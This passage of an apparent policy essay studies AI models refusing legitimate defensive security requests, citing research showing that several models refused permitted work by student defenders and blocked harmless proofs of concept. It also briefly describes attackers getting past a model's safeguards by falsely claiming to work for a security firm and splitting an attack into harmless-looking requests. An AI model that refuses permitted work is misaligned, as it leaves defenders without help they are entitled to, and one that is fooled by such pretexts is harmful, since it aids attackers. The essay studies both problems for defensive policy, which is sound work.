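The CERT Coordination Center, which handled security emergencies for the early internet, agreed that the weaknesses were not new but warned that an easy, widely available tool for finding them increased the threat to sites that had not fixed them (CERT/CC, 1995). It had examined a test version of SATAN before the release, and it published a list of the weaknesses the tool checked for, with advice on fixing them. It also told administrators that running SATAN would give them the same information an attacker would get.

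CERT's records show no wave of break-ins in 1995. *Security Incidents on the Internet* (Howard, 1998) analyzed 4,299 incidents reported from 1989 to 1995. Reports had grown by at least 41% every year until 1994, then fell slightly in 1995. Scanners of any kind appeared in 2.6% of the incidents, and password problems in 22%.

These records would have missed a lot. They end nine months after SATAN came out, and a tool is recorded for only 18% of incidents. A site might never have noticed that it had been scanned, and Howard warns that the number of reports is a poor measure of security. The figures are good evidence against a catastrophe but not against a moderate increase in break-ins.

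There is also little sign that SATAN did much for the sites that most needed it. In late 1996 Farmer used it to scan 1,734 prominent computers belonging to banks, newspapers, US federal agencies and other organizations, without asking permission or breaking in. *Conclusions and Recommendations* (Farmer, 1996) reports that up to 65% had significant weaknesses, and that an intruder could have taken over almost a third with hardly any effort. Of 469 randomly chosen computers, 33% had weaknesses. Any of these organizations could have run the same free scan and found the same problems.

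Hardly anyone noticed the survey either. Farmer writes in *Testing methodology* that the scans could easily have been mistaken for an attack and that several free programs would each have detected them, yet only three e-mails came back. The administrators who did use SATAN presumably benefited, but nobody counted them, so we can't tell how many more sites would have been open to intruders without it.

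### Metasploit and ready-made exploits

Metasploit, which the researcher H. D. Moore released in 2003, is a free collection of exploits with a common set of controls. Unlike SATAN, which only pointed out weaknesses, it can break in. A user picks an exploit, enters the target's address, and chooses what should happen if the attack works, such as opening a command line on the other machine. Testers use it to prove that a weakness is real or that a patch works. The security company Rapid7 bought the project in 2009 and kept the basic version free.

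A Windows flaw called BlueKeep shows how attackers and defenders both use such code. Microsoft released a patch in May 2019, almost four months before Metasploit's developers published an exploit in September. They left out automatic targeting, so users had to enter details of each target by hand. In early November, somebody used the code to install cryptocurrency-mining software on machines whose owners had still not patched them. The researcher Kevin Beaumont discovered the attacks because they kept crashing a set of honeypots. The self-spreading worm that many people had feared did not appear.

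Defenders seldom get that long. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) followed 75,807 vulnerabilities over six years. Only 3,164 (about 4%) had a public exploit. For those, the median time to publication was two days, but the mean was 91 days because some exploits came much later. Attackers can also be quick. SC Media reports that honeypots run by the security company Trustwave recorded attacks on one prominent flaw six days after someone posted demonstration code.

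People who publish exploits early argue that it pushes organizations to patch faster and helps them detect attacks sooner. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* tested both claims for flaws published from 2017 to 2020, using attack records and data on 13 million devices at nearly 500 organizations, and found support for neither. When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks started an average of 98 days earlier, and organizations took about 10 days longer to fix the flaws.

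An earlier volume in the series, Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* (2020), compared the progress of attackers and defenders on 473 exploited flaws. It found that attackers were ahead for about 9 of the 15 months studied, and for 12 of the 15 when exploit code came out before the patch.

These comparisons don't prove that the early code caused the early attacks. A researcher may publish an exploit because attackers are already using the flaw, or researchers and attackers may be drawn to the same target. The data on repairs came from Kenna Security, which sold software for deciding what to patch first, so its customers were probably more organized than the average clinic. Still, the pattern is clear enough to favor waiting for the patch before releasing exploit code. It doesn't justify keeping flaws secret. In *I once called vuln researchers NVPs. Are they MVPs instead?*,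 Cyentia stresses that its findings concern the release of exploits, and that the disclosure of vulnerabilities now works much as it should.

The harm these studies describe comes from publishing working exploit code while other people are still exposed. They are not evidence against letting the volunteer make an exploit for the unpacking program, use it to test the patch, and keep it private.

### Cobalt Strike and screened customers

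Cobalt Strike is the closest earlier parallel to a trusted access program. Raphael Mudge released it in 2012 for red teaming. Once a tester breaks into a computer, the tool leaves a small program there that receives instructions, hides its traffic and helps the tester reach other machines. Fortra, which now owns it, charges thousands of dollars per user a year and checks buyers before selling to them.

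Criminals got Cobalt Strike anyway. They shared cracked copies, which run without a valid license, and the tool became a standard part of ransomware attacks. The security company Proofpoint recorded 161% more malicious use in 2020 than in 2019. Some criminals also paid for genuine copies. In leaked chats that the journalist Brian Krebs examined, members of the ransomware group Conti described paying $60,000 for a license, with about half going to a company that would buy it on the group's behalf.

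Screening did delay access to new versions somewhat, but this was a small advantage because the old versions still work well. When Google studied cracked copies in 2022, it found they were usually at least one version behind the one on sale. It then published detection rules for the older versions and deliberately left out the newest, so that defenders could block the cracked copies without disrupting paying testers.

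In March 2023 a US court allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that healthcare organizations use to share warnings, to disrupt the servers and web addresses that criminals used with cracked copies of Fortra's Cobalt Strike. Microsoft linked the ransomware families involved to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organizations in over 19 countries. In a June 2024 operation, police forces reported 690 internet addresses to service providers, and 593 were offline by the end of the week. In March 2025 Fortra said the number of unauthorized copies seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years.

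This large drop suggests that acting against misuse can work even years after a tool has leaked. But Fortra was measuring its own campaign's success, and it counted copies rather than victims. Some attackers had moved to other tools before the court order, including Sliver, which is free, and Brute Ratel, another commercial product that criminals had cracked. Nobody has shown that hospitals suffered fewer ransomware attacks because of the campaign.

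Legitimate testers kept a well-maintained tool throughout, and their clients gained from realistic tests. Small defenders benefited much less. Few could afford a license or would have known how to use the tool, yet they were exposed to attacks using cracked copies like everyone else.

### Export controls and copyright law

Governments have also tried to control security tools by law. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about forty countries, including the United States and most of Europe, on which weapons and dual-use goods need an export license. In December 2013 its members extended it to tools for making, delivering or controlling "intrusion software", mainly to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments.

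The definition covered software that gets around a computer's protections and either takes data or makes a program run instructions from outside. That describes spyware, but also almost any exploit, including the file the volunteer wanted. The controls applied to the tools for producing and delivering an exploit, and to the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not to the exploit itself. Researchers pointed out that the rules exempted anything already public. Someone who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might therefore need a license to explain it to the company privately, but not to publish it where attackers could also read it.

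In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed its own version of the rules, which would normally have denied licenses for anything with zero-day capabilities. The department received almost 300 comments, most of them critical. That autumn HP withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers win prizes for demonstrating new flaws that the makers then fix. The organizer blamed Japan's export rules.

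The United States dropped its proposal and went back to negotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted technical information that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to incidents. The US rules took effect in March 2022, with an exception that lets people share most security work across most borders without a license.

It is hard to say what the controls achieved against spyware. In 2016 Italy revoked the global export license of Hacking Team, a spyware company with customers in repressive countries, but the company could still sell within the European Union and apply for individual licenses. Nobody has counted the sales that the rules prevented, or the flaws that researchers left unreported because they feared breaking the law. Defining a dangerous security tool by what it does proved difficult, so the members exempted certain purposes instead.

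US copyright law went the opposite way, starting with a general ban and then loosening it. Since 1998 it has forbidden people to bypass the digital locks on copyrighted works, including the software in cars and insulin pumps. The Librarian of Congress can grant exceptions every three years, and in 2015 allowed good-faith security research on lawfully acquired consumer devices, cars and some medical devices. Most of this exception took effect a year later, and the Librarian has since widened it.

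Carmakers had warned that the exception could endanger drivers. Nobody keeps a record of which discoveries depended on it or whether attackers learned from them, so both the benefit and the danger are hard to measure. Researchers clearly gained some legal safety, but only for their own work. The exception lets a researcher break a lock but doesn't let anyone distribute a tool for breaking it, so it gives people a claim to non-interference but not to provision.

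### How far the comparison with AI holds

Unlike users of these tools, customers of a hosted AI model never get a copy. SATAN and Metasploit could not be recalled once people had downloaded them, and Fortra and its partners needed two years to reduce the number of cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. Anthropic can read suspicious requests, as it did when it detected the 2025 espionage campaign, and can close an account the same day. The evidence from these tools therefore overstates the risk of access to hosted models and applies much better to open-weight models.

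Hosting does not help much against a customer like Conti, which would sign up through a real company, give a plausible purpose and send requests that look just like a tester's.

When a provider controls a tool, defenders can also lose access to it. An administrator who downloaded SATAN in 1995 could keep using it whatever Silicon Graphics or CERT thought, while Fable 5's users lost it overnight in June 2026. Copyright law gives them little help. In 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to create an exception for people who test AI models for bias and other harms. The Copyright Office concluded that the main obstacle for these researchers was the restrictions companies placed on their own services, rather than copyright law.

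The other large difference is how much skill the user needs. SATAN looked for known weaknesses, and Metasploit runs exploits that somebody has already written. A capable model can search for a flaw that nobody has published, write the exploit, and try something else when it fails. CERT worried in 1995 that an easy tool would let less skilled people find weaknesses, and there is more reason to worry about a model that supplies much of the skill itself. The fact that the internet survived SATAN is not very reassuring, because attackers who used it still had to know how to break in.

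But defenders lacked skill too. The banks that Farmer scanned could have used the scanner for free, but they had nobody to run it and act on the results. A model that can explain a finding and write the fix might help where SATAN didn't, if someone at the bank asks it to.

The studies of disclosure apply best to AI, because they concern the order in which attackers and defenders get information, whether a person or an AI produced it. But models that turn patches into exploits make publishing the patch first less of an advantage, because attackers can now develop an exploit in less than the 16 days they needed on average in 2003.

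## Would access help organizations without security staff?

Access to a strong model would make it much easier for a town water utility to find security weaknesses, but most of the work of fixing them would remain. The United States has nearly 49,500 community water systems, and 81% serve 3,300 people or fewer (Congressional Research Service, *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents*, 2026). Most small utilities have no security chief, no team watching for intrusions and no budget for either (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

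### Two hundred findings at a water utility

A utility might have three employees and a contractor who looks after the office computers. If an AI company approved the utility's application for access, a model could examine its billing website, its office network and its controllers, the small industrial computers that run the pumps. The model might report 200 possible flaws.

Someone first has to find out which of the utility's 200 reports describe real vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues assume that an expert needs half an hour to two hours to check a report, so checking all 200 would take 100 to 400 hours, or up to ten working weeks. When Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports about Firefox, Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. At the same rate, about 39 of the utility's reports would be real. These estimates are rough, because a browser is very different from a small utility's network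 and newer models may raise fewer false alarms. The model can do some of the checking, but a test that crashes a controller may also stop a pump.

Ranking the flaws may go better. The security company Trail of Bits found that models without guidance rate everything as critical, and that written threat models and severity criteria help a lot (*Introducing Patch the Planet*, 2026). The utility's operators can't judge a memory error, but they can give the model information it needs, such as which pump the town depends on and which one can be off for a day.

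Suppose 20 of the 39 flaws are missing updates, 15 are unsafe settings, and 4 are in the controllers' own software. The contractor can correct many of the settings within days, and the updates already exist. The four controller flaws will take much longer because the utility depends on the manufacturer to fix them. Even if a model could write a correct patch, the utility would probably have no source code to apply it to.

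*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* recounts that after Heartbleed, users of industrial control systems waited weeks for the manufacturer's update, or never got one if the manufacturer had gone out of business. Without an update, a utility can still put its controllers behind a firewall or take them off the internet.

When the update arrives, the utility should test it on a spare controller, if it has one. Then somebody has to install it without cutting off the town's water, which may mean running the pumps by hand for a few hours and restoring the old version if the new one fails. A model can write a plan for this work, but the utility still needs people who can carry it out.

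Organizations with far more staff also fail at this stage. The credit agency Equifax started patching a serious flaw soon after learning of it in March 2017, but missed an old application that still ran the vulnerable software. Attackers got in two months later and stole records on about 148 million Americans. A model that kept an accurate list of Equifax's systems might have prevented this, and would not have needed offensive skill.

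The attacks on American water systems in July 2026 did not depend on obscure flaws either. SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA* reports that the attackers typically went after controllers connected directly to a cellular modem. Some utilities suffered disruptions, though ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) reported no widespread interruption to water supplies. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, advised utilities to route remote access through a firewall or another secure gateway. A utility could have found and closed these openings without a restricted model if someone had known to look.

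### Why slow organizations stay slow

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that many organizations have neglected security because they expected to be left alone, given how few skilled attackers there were. It cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

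Organizations without security staff tend to spend more on security only after an attack. The paper predicts that this will work badly once AI makes attacks cheap, because many victims will want to hire the same few specialists at once, and repairing old systems can take years. It says that AI will help software makers write patches faster, but that most organizations are held back by how slowly they install the patches they already have.

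AI agents have become much better at long technical jobs since the 2025 paper. An agent might now be able to list a utility's devices, match them to known flaws and prepare the updates, which would reduce the delay. The utility would still need someone with the authority to interrupt the service.

Some water utilities have little time even for free security training. Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* describes a free program, without any AI, that taught basics such as strong passwords and software updates. Of the 113 utilities that expressed interest, 72 started and 43 finished. Most participants needed much longer than the planned six weeks. In a survey about what might stop them from acting on the training, 26 of 57 respondents named a lack of security staff and 24 named a lack of money. One described themselves as "the only employee". All of these utilities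 had volunteered, so a typical small utility would probably find even less time for a free AI tool.

### Can a model replace the missing staff?

In June 2026, while the US order was blocking access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, security experts told Axios that smaller companies did not need the strongest models. Phil Venables, the former Google Cloud security chief, said that a company without Mythos could run an ordinary GPT, Claude or Gemini model on its code and still find plenty of vulnerabilities. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* also cites Verizon figures that only about a quarter of incidents at companies with fewer than 1,000 employees involved a hacker exploiting a vulnerability. Better bug-finding would do little about the other incidents.

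Jaya Baloo, chief operating officer of the security company Aisle, disagrees. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Baloo argues that large companies can make up for restricted access with people and money, while small ones need AI to do the work of people they can't hire. Restrictions would therefore widen the gap between them.

Baloo's company, Aisle, sells AI security tools, and its results partly support the other side. Aisle used a mix of models to find six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, while Mythos Preview found one. This suggests that a small company can get good results from a well-designed product that doesn't use the most restricted model, though the comparison was not controlled.

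Baloo's argument is stronger where nobody can check the model's work. An expert can use a mediocre model and throw out its false alarms, but the utility's staff can't, so they may need a more reliable one. If the restricted models make fewer mistakes, that is a good reason to give small defenders access to the models' assessments, but not necessarily to let them use the models to write exploits.

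There is little sign that any model is reliable enough to work at a utility unsupervised. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) warns that even frontier models produce many false positives when they look for flaws, which is why the company pays engineers to check every finding. Models have improved since that statement in June, and a utility's work differs from searching source code. A fair test would give some utilities a model alone and others a model and a visiting engineer, then compare what they had fixed after six months.

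### Maintainers have the skill but not the time

Open-source maintainers can usually judge a report and write a fix, so they are better placed than the utility to use a strong model. But they lack time. To deal with one plausible report, a maintainer may have to reconstruct unfamiliar code, work out which versions are affected, test a fix and coordinate a release, often unpaid. Other people's AI tools add to this work. Baloo mentions that curl's maintainer announced a month's break from reviewing reports to get back to development.

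Pesoli and colleagues argue that the scarce resource is now the capacity to check, fix and release, and no longer the ability to find flaws. They break the cost of a repaired flaw into parts:

cost per accepted fix = (searching + checking + preparing the fix + maintainer's review) ÷ number of real flaws

A better model mainly reduces the cost of searching. For a campaign like the one on Firefox, one estimate is $227 to $909 per accepted vulnerability for running the model, and $255 to $2,545 for checking its reports. Both ranges rest on assumed prices and hours. If they are roughly right, checking makes up at least a fifth of the combined cost, and possibly more than nine tenths, so that much would remain even if searching were free. Writing fixes would cost extra.

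A model can also reduce the work caused by duplicate reports and false alarms if somebody sets it up well. Trail of Bits considers duplicates the easiest problem, since simple AI tools can compare a new report with the open ones. False alarms are harder, but good security documentation greatly reduced them in one cryptography project.

OpenAI and Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet in June to take over some of this work. An engineer spends a week on a project, checks what the models find, and submits patches along with the reports. The engineers use OpenAI's restricted models, so maintainers benefit without needing approval to use them. Maintainers also get six months of ChatGPT Pro. In the first week, the team covered 19 projects and submitted 64 sets of proposed changes, of which the maintainers accepted 37.

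Maintainers can fix bugs quickly when the reports are good. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, wrote and merged eight fixes within hours. One maintainer quoted in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* says that other AI reports are typically right about the bug but almost always wrong about the project's security model. Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish, so they don't show how satisfied maintainers are in general.

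The program's public counts are more informative. The table compares an earlier count from OpenAI's *Daybreak* page with a later one from Trail of Bits.

| | Earlier count | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| Codebases under review | 41 | 72 |
| Issues found | 858 | 2,055 |
| Patches written | 263 | 679 |
| Fixes accepted by maintainers | 143 | 472 |

The share of issues with an accepted fix rose from 17% to 23%, but the number still without a patch more than doubled, from about 600 to 1,376. Some were probably too recent to have a patch yet. Still, the backlog grew even though the program pays specialists to write fixes, which strongly supports the view that repair is the limiting step.

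A week with one of these engineers would probably help the volunteer with the unpacking program more than a Daybreak account would. The engineer could confirm the stranger's report and draft the patch. But the engineers' program selects its projects, and it had a growing waiting list within a week of starting. Its early participants included some of the best-known open-source projects, such as curl, Python and Go.

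### What the subsidies pay for

On September 3, OpenAI committed $1 billion to defenders with few resources. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to operators of essential services, including water systems and electric grids, along with state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. The program started in the United States, and OpenAI said it planned to expand to partner countries within weeks. By late September, OpenAI was giving Ukraine access to Daybreak, according to Abdullahi's *OpenAI Gives Ukraine Daybreak AI Tools to Defend Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Anthropic has also offered credits to state and local governments.

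Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products. If OpenAI can run the models for less than it charges, the credit will cost it less than $1 billion in cash. OpenAI wants defenders to use the credit within six months. That is very fast for utilities like those that struggled to fit in a six-week training course, so organizations that already have technical staff may use most of it.

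OpenAI recognizes that access does little without training and support. It started a pilot to give some water systems and public agencies hands-on help, working with MS-ISAC, an organization that shares threat warnings and other defenses among state and local bodies. It has not said how many are taking part. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* adds that many operators also need more workers who understand the physical systems they protect, and model credits can't pay those workers' wages.

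A 2018 law authorized technical help for water systems of all sizes, but Congress has not funded the cybersecurity part, according to the Congressional Research Service. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* recommends that governments provide or subsidize security audits for small organizations, partly because customers and the public bear much of the harm from an attack.

By early December, three months into OpenAI's program, there seemed to be no public figures on how many utilities had used the credits or what they had fixed. OpenAI's nearest evidence comes from its earlier offer of up to $1 million in credits and help after the July attacks. The company says teams used this support to check system settings, develop patches and confirm fixes while the water kept running, but it gives no numbers. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* gives a usage figure of up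 to 300 billion tokens a month for NATO, which has plenty of security staff. That figure measures how much text the models processed, not how many weaknesses were repaired.

Programs that send people to utilities report reaching few of them. The US Environmental Protection Agency identified weaknesses at 277 water systems in 2025 and worked on individual fixes (EPA, 2026). The Water Watch Center, which a rural water association and a group of volunteer hackers launched in August, offers monitoring and other help to utilities serving fewer than 10,000 people. Teale (2026), in *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*, reports that more than 100 systems had contacted the center by late November. About 45,000 American utilities are that small, and reaching them all at 277 a year would take more than 160 years. If a model let each visiting specialist handle ten times as many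 utilities, it would still take 16 years, which is far too slow.

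## How should a model answer a defensive request it cannot verify?

In late 2026, most leading closed models would not demonstrate a security flaw, even when the demonstration would do little to help an attacker. A model that can't check who is asking could do better by judging what its answer would let someone do, and by giving partial help when full help would be unsafe.

### What models refuse

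In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The students have permission for this work, so a model has no good reason to refuse their requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 of these requests and the answers of three models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT‑4o refused 10.2%, and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%.

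The models refused requests for system hardening (tightening a computer's settings) most often, at 43.8%. They refused 34.3% of requests for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment and 18.9% for incident response, but never refused to analyze logs. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for other requests.

Claiming permission seemed to make refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition, the defending team or similar signs of authorization, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers rewrote the refused requests to remove these signs, the group's refusal rate fell to 13.7%. They suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with people trying to trick them. In a separate post, Campbell adds that describing an attack already under way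 made refusals slightly less likely, but not if the request also contained attack-related words or a claim of permission.

Requests that mention exploits may also ask for riskier things, so the 2.72 figure doesn't prove that the words themselves caused the refusals. When Campbell and colleagues tried to predict refusals from attack-related words and claims of permission, they did little better than chance (0.57, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). They did much better (0.83) using a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning. The models were evidently reacting to how closely a request resembled a harmful one. This is a problem for defenders because studying an attack resembles planning one.

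The reported refusal rates are probably higher than the true rates. The researchers used a program that looked for phrases typical of refusals, including "could be used for", which can also appear in a helpful answer that ends with a warning. In a check of 200 answers, the program counted 50% as refusals and human readers counted 35%. Some findings also rest on few cases. Judging from the published percentages, only about 120 requests contained the attack-related words, and only about ten of those also claimed permission. The finding that models refused half of the requests with both is therefore based on about five refusals.

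Newer models still have this problem. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that GPT‑5.4 refused legitimate security work in two or three of every five runs. The best recent evidence comes from *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models in November on 430 known flaws. For each flaw, the models had three separate tasks: find and explain it, write a proof of concept, and write a full exploit.

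Three security experts rated how much each proof of concept would help an attacker, on a four-level scale. At level 1 it only triggers the flaw, and at level 2 it gives the attacker some limited control. At level 3 it provides a strong, reusable means of attack, and at level 4 it does what an attacker wants, or would with trivial changes. Saebo and colleagues counted explanations and the first two levels as safe, and everything else as risky.

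Five of the seven closed models refused every request for an exploit or proof of concept, including the 157 safe ones. Including requests for explanations, they refused 28% to 62% of all safe requests. GPT‑6 Astra scored highest of the five and explained nearly every flaw. But a rule that allowed all explanations and blocked everything else would have scored slightly higher, so Astra showed no ability to tell a harmless proof of concept from a dangerous one.

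The other two closed models provided some proofs but were poor at telling which were safe. Opus 4.8 refused 93.0% of the safe proofs and only 75.8% of the risky ones. The three open-weight models hardly refused anything and succeeded at about 60% of the risky tasks that the researchers could check.

Almost all of the closed models' refusals (99.5%) came from the companies' filters or from an automatic switch to another model. Training a model to understand defenders better will therefore change little if a filter stops the request first. The study also counts a switch as a refusal, which may make Anthropic's Opus 5.5 look worse than it is in practice. Opus 5.5 accounted for the largest share of refused safe requests, but nearly all of its refusals were switches to the older Opus 5, which might have answered.

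### Intent, content and identity

A company can base its decision on the purpose users state, the content of their request, or their identity. What users say is the weakest basis because anyone can make the same claim. The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign, for example, told Claude that they worked for a security firm.

Saebo and colleagues tested such claims on five models by adding one of four sentences to some requests, presenting the work as a lab assignment, a security team's job, a penetration test for a client, or a benchmark. Three models hardly changed their behavior. Opus 5.5 helped with fewer safe requests when any of the four sentences was added, which is similar to what Campbell and colleagues found in older models. GPT‑5.6 Terra refused 54.5% of the risky requests without an added sentence, and between 20.8% and 50.6% with one. A company would want neither result, because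 honest defenders who explained themselves would get less help from Opus 5.5, and attackers could get more help from GPT‑5.6 Terra by making the same claims.

In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (February 2026, partly funded by the AI Security Institute), Linder, Segal and colleagues propose judging requests by their technical content instead. They illustrate the problem with a request to search a company's cloud storage for files whose names contain words like "password", download them, and delete the last 24 hours of access logs. Three leading models refused the request when it was introduced one way and complied when it was introduced another way, although the work was identical.

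Linder and colleagues asked experts to rate requests and ignore their stated purpose. The experts thought the cloud request would contribute meaningfully to an attack, and rated it as medium risk, fairly low in technical difficulty and of limited value for defense. They also thought legitimate users would seldom make it. A defender might search for exposed passwords but has little reason to erase the record of the search, so the models were probably wrong to comply with either version.

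A model still shouldn't ignore stated intent completely. Anyone can easily claim innocence, but few people falsely announce that they are planning a crime. A model can therefore reasonably refuse someone who admits to stealing passwords, even if it gives no credit to someone who denies it.

The table rates two files on the framework's five properties. Both files would help the volunteer from the first section check the reported flaw in the unpacking program. The ratings are illustrative, and experts might disagree with them.

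| Property | Scale | A file that crashes the program | A file that makes the program run a command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution: how much of an attack the model would carry out | None to near-full automation | Minimal | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk: the likely harm if the user is an attacker | Negligible to catastrophic | Low | High, because thousands of other programs include the code |
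| Technical complexity: the expertise the answer shows | Non-expert to expert | Practitioner | Expert |
| Defensive benefit: how much the answer improves the user's security | Negligible to essential | Moderate | Moderate |
| Expected frequency: how often legitimate users ask for this | Extremely rare to extremely common | Occasional | Quite uncommon |

A company still has to decide which combinations to allow, and Linder and colleagues offer three sample policies without recommending one. The strictest allows a request only if its risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. Under this policy, the model would give the volunteer the crashing file and refuse to provide the other one. Linder and colleagues say this policy would block many legitimate requests. The most permissive policy allows some requests that contribute meaningfully to an attack and carry medium risk, so the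 model might provide the second file if the experts rated its risk as medium instead of high.

The framework seems to undervalue people like the volunteer. It defines defensive benefit as better security for the user or the user's organization, but its risk scale includes harm that spreads through other people's software. The volunteer's program therefore gets a high risk rating because so many others depend on it, but the protection a patch would give them doesn't count as a benefit. A fairer version would count both the harms and the benefits to other people.

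Tests by Saebo and colleagues support separating requests by content. They gave two open-weight models a working proof of concept and asked them to turn it into an exploit. With a level 4 proof, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 26 of 27 cases, up from 15 without one. With a level 3 proof, its successes rose from 14 to 17 of 24. Neither model produced an exploit for nine additional flaws that had only a level 1 proof. The volunteer's crashing file would probably be at that level, so withholding it would do little to stop an attacker.

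Judging content has two weaknesses. First, even the trained experts in *CyberDualEval* gave the same rating in only 52.5% of comparisons, though they agreed on whether a proof was safe in 82.4%. Second, an attacker can split the work into requests that each look harmless, as happened in the 2025 campaign. Linder and colleagues accept that a company must therefore also watch for patterns across a user's requests.

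Checking identity gives the company someone to hold responsible. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* describes how OpenAI in August delayed Astra because of its abilities, then three days later released GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which it had trained to refuse less, to vetted users only. But a passport doesn't show who owns the server that a user wants to test, and most people without approval aren't criminals. Identity checks work best when the company also considers the content of the request. It could answer low-risk requests the same way for everyone and accept more risk from users it has checked, as Linder and colleagues suggest.

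### Weighing benefit against harm

A simple expected-value test brings these considerations together. Suppose a share p of the people who send a certain request are malicious. An answer is worth B to each honest user. An attack causes harm H if it succeeds, and the answer raises its chance of success by m, which is the model's marginal contribution. Helping is favored when

(1 − p)B > p · m · H

Suppose 1% of people who ask for an exploit like the volunteer's are malicious. An honest user saves $200 worth of work, a successful attack costs its victims $50,000, and the exploit raises the chance of success by 2 percentage points. The expected benefit per request is 0.99 × $200 = $198, and the expected harm is 0.01 × 0.02 × $50,000 = $10. The model should therefore help, and should keep helping until about one in six of the people asking is malicious.

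Now suppose that one malicious user in a thousand could use the exploit to do $1 billion in damage, for example by shutting down many hospitals at once. Such users send only one in 100,000 of these requests, but they raise the average harm of a successful attack from $50,000 to about $1.05 million. The table shows how this changes the answer. All the numbers are invented.

| Case | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Better choice |
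|---|---|---|---|
| Only ordinary attacks | $198 | $10 | Help |
| One malicious user in 1,000 can do $1 billion in damage | $198 | $210 | Refuse |
| The same, but an open-weight model offers similar help, so m falls to 0.5 points | $198 | $52 | Help |
| The same as the second case, but the model gives only a crashing file, worth $150, and m is 0.2 points | $149 | $21 | Give the crashing file |

The second case is close, and the result depends on the share of users who are malicious, which nobody can measure well. If one user in 10,000 were malicious instead of one in 1,000, the expected harm would be only $30. Companies can estimate how often users break their rules, but catastrophic attacks are too rare for their frequency to be estimated reliably. Linder and colleagues note that a small share of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm. They therefore judge danger by what a single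 answer could do, and usefulness by the total value of answering for all legitimate users.

People who disagree about refusals often focus on different terms in the formula, and they can all be right about the same request. Those who want identity checks are trying to reduce p, while those who point to open-weight models argue that m is small. Others want the model to offer a safer substitute, accepting a lower B in return for a much lower m.

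But the formula multiplies an average m by an average H, which is correct only if the two are unrelated. Someone capable of shutting down many hospitals may already be skilled enough to need little help, in which case the second row of the table overstates the danger. The value of p can also change, because attackers who learn which requests a company allows will start sending those. And B should include the benefit to the people protected by the volunteer's patch, which could easily far exceed the value of the volunteer's saved time.

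Adding up the benefits and harms also leaves out who gains and who loses. The person who asks gets most of the immediate benefit, while the victims of an attack never agreed to the risk. But an honest user who is refused is burdened because of what strangers might do. Companies may reasonably refuse some requests on these grounds, but they should then burden honest users as little as possible.

### What the companies' guidance says

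OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. It announced a revision on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The revision organizes the guidance around five values: models should serve what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to decide for themselves, and take care in their work. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. A new section on context explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to work out what a person intends.

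The firmest limits in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbid using the company's models to help create cyber, biological or nuclear weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found these limits unchanged in the new version. Under the 2025 version, models should follow users' instructions on lesser dangers unless they fall into categories that require a refusal or a "safe completion", an answer that helps as far as it safely can. Mowshowitz notes that under the new version, models should ask for clarification or offer safer alternatives when needed.

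In the volunteer's case, this guidance favors an answer between providing the exploit and refusing. If the model can see that the user has been fixing bugs in the unpacking program for months, it has evidence about the user's purpose that is harder to fake than a claim to be a maintainer. The model could then ask whether a crash would be enough to confirm the report.

The guidance is less clear when the user really needs the exploit. Mowshowitz criticizes many of the Spec's new examples for having obvious answers that don't show what to do in hard cases. The Spec also covers only how the model should behave, not when a separate filter should intervene, and a filter can block the volunteer's request however well OpenAI has taught the model to weigh context.

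Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasizes character and virtue, which Mowshowitz contrasts with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. Anthropic's most concrete guidance on security work is in its usage policy and the rules for its classifiers. The policy depends on the owner's permission, which the classifiers can't detect. In practice, both companies rely heavily on the user's identity to decide requests that their written principles would leave to judgment.

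### Between full help and refusal

A model can help the volunteer in many ways without writing an exploit. It can explain how the reported flaw would work and identify which lines of code to examine. It can write a detection rule that flags files whose headers contain the wrong size. It can also write the missing check straight away, since for a flaw this simple, that may take less work than proving the flaw can be exploited.

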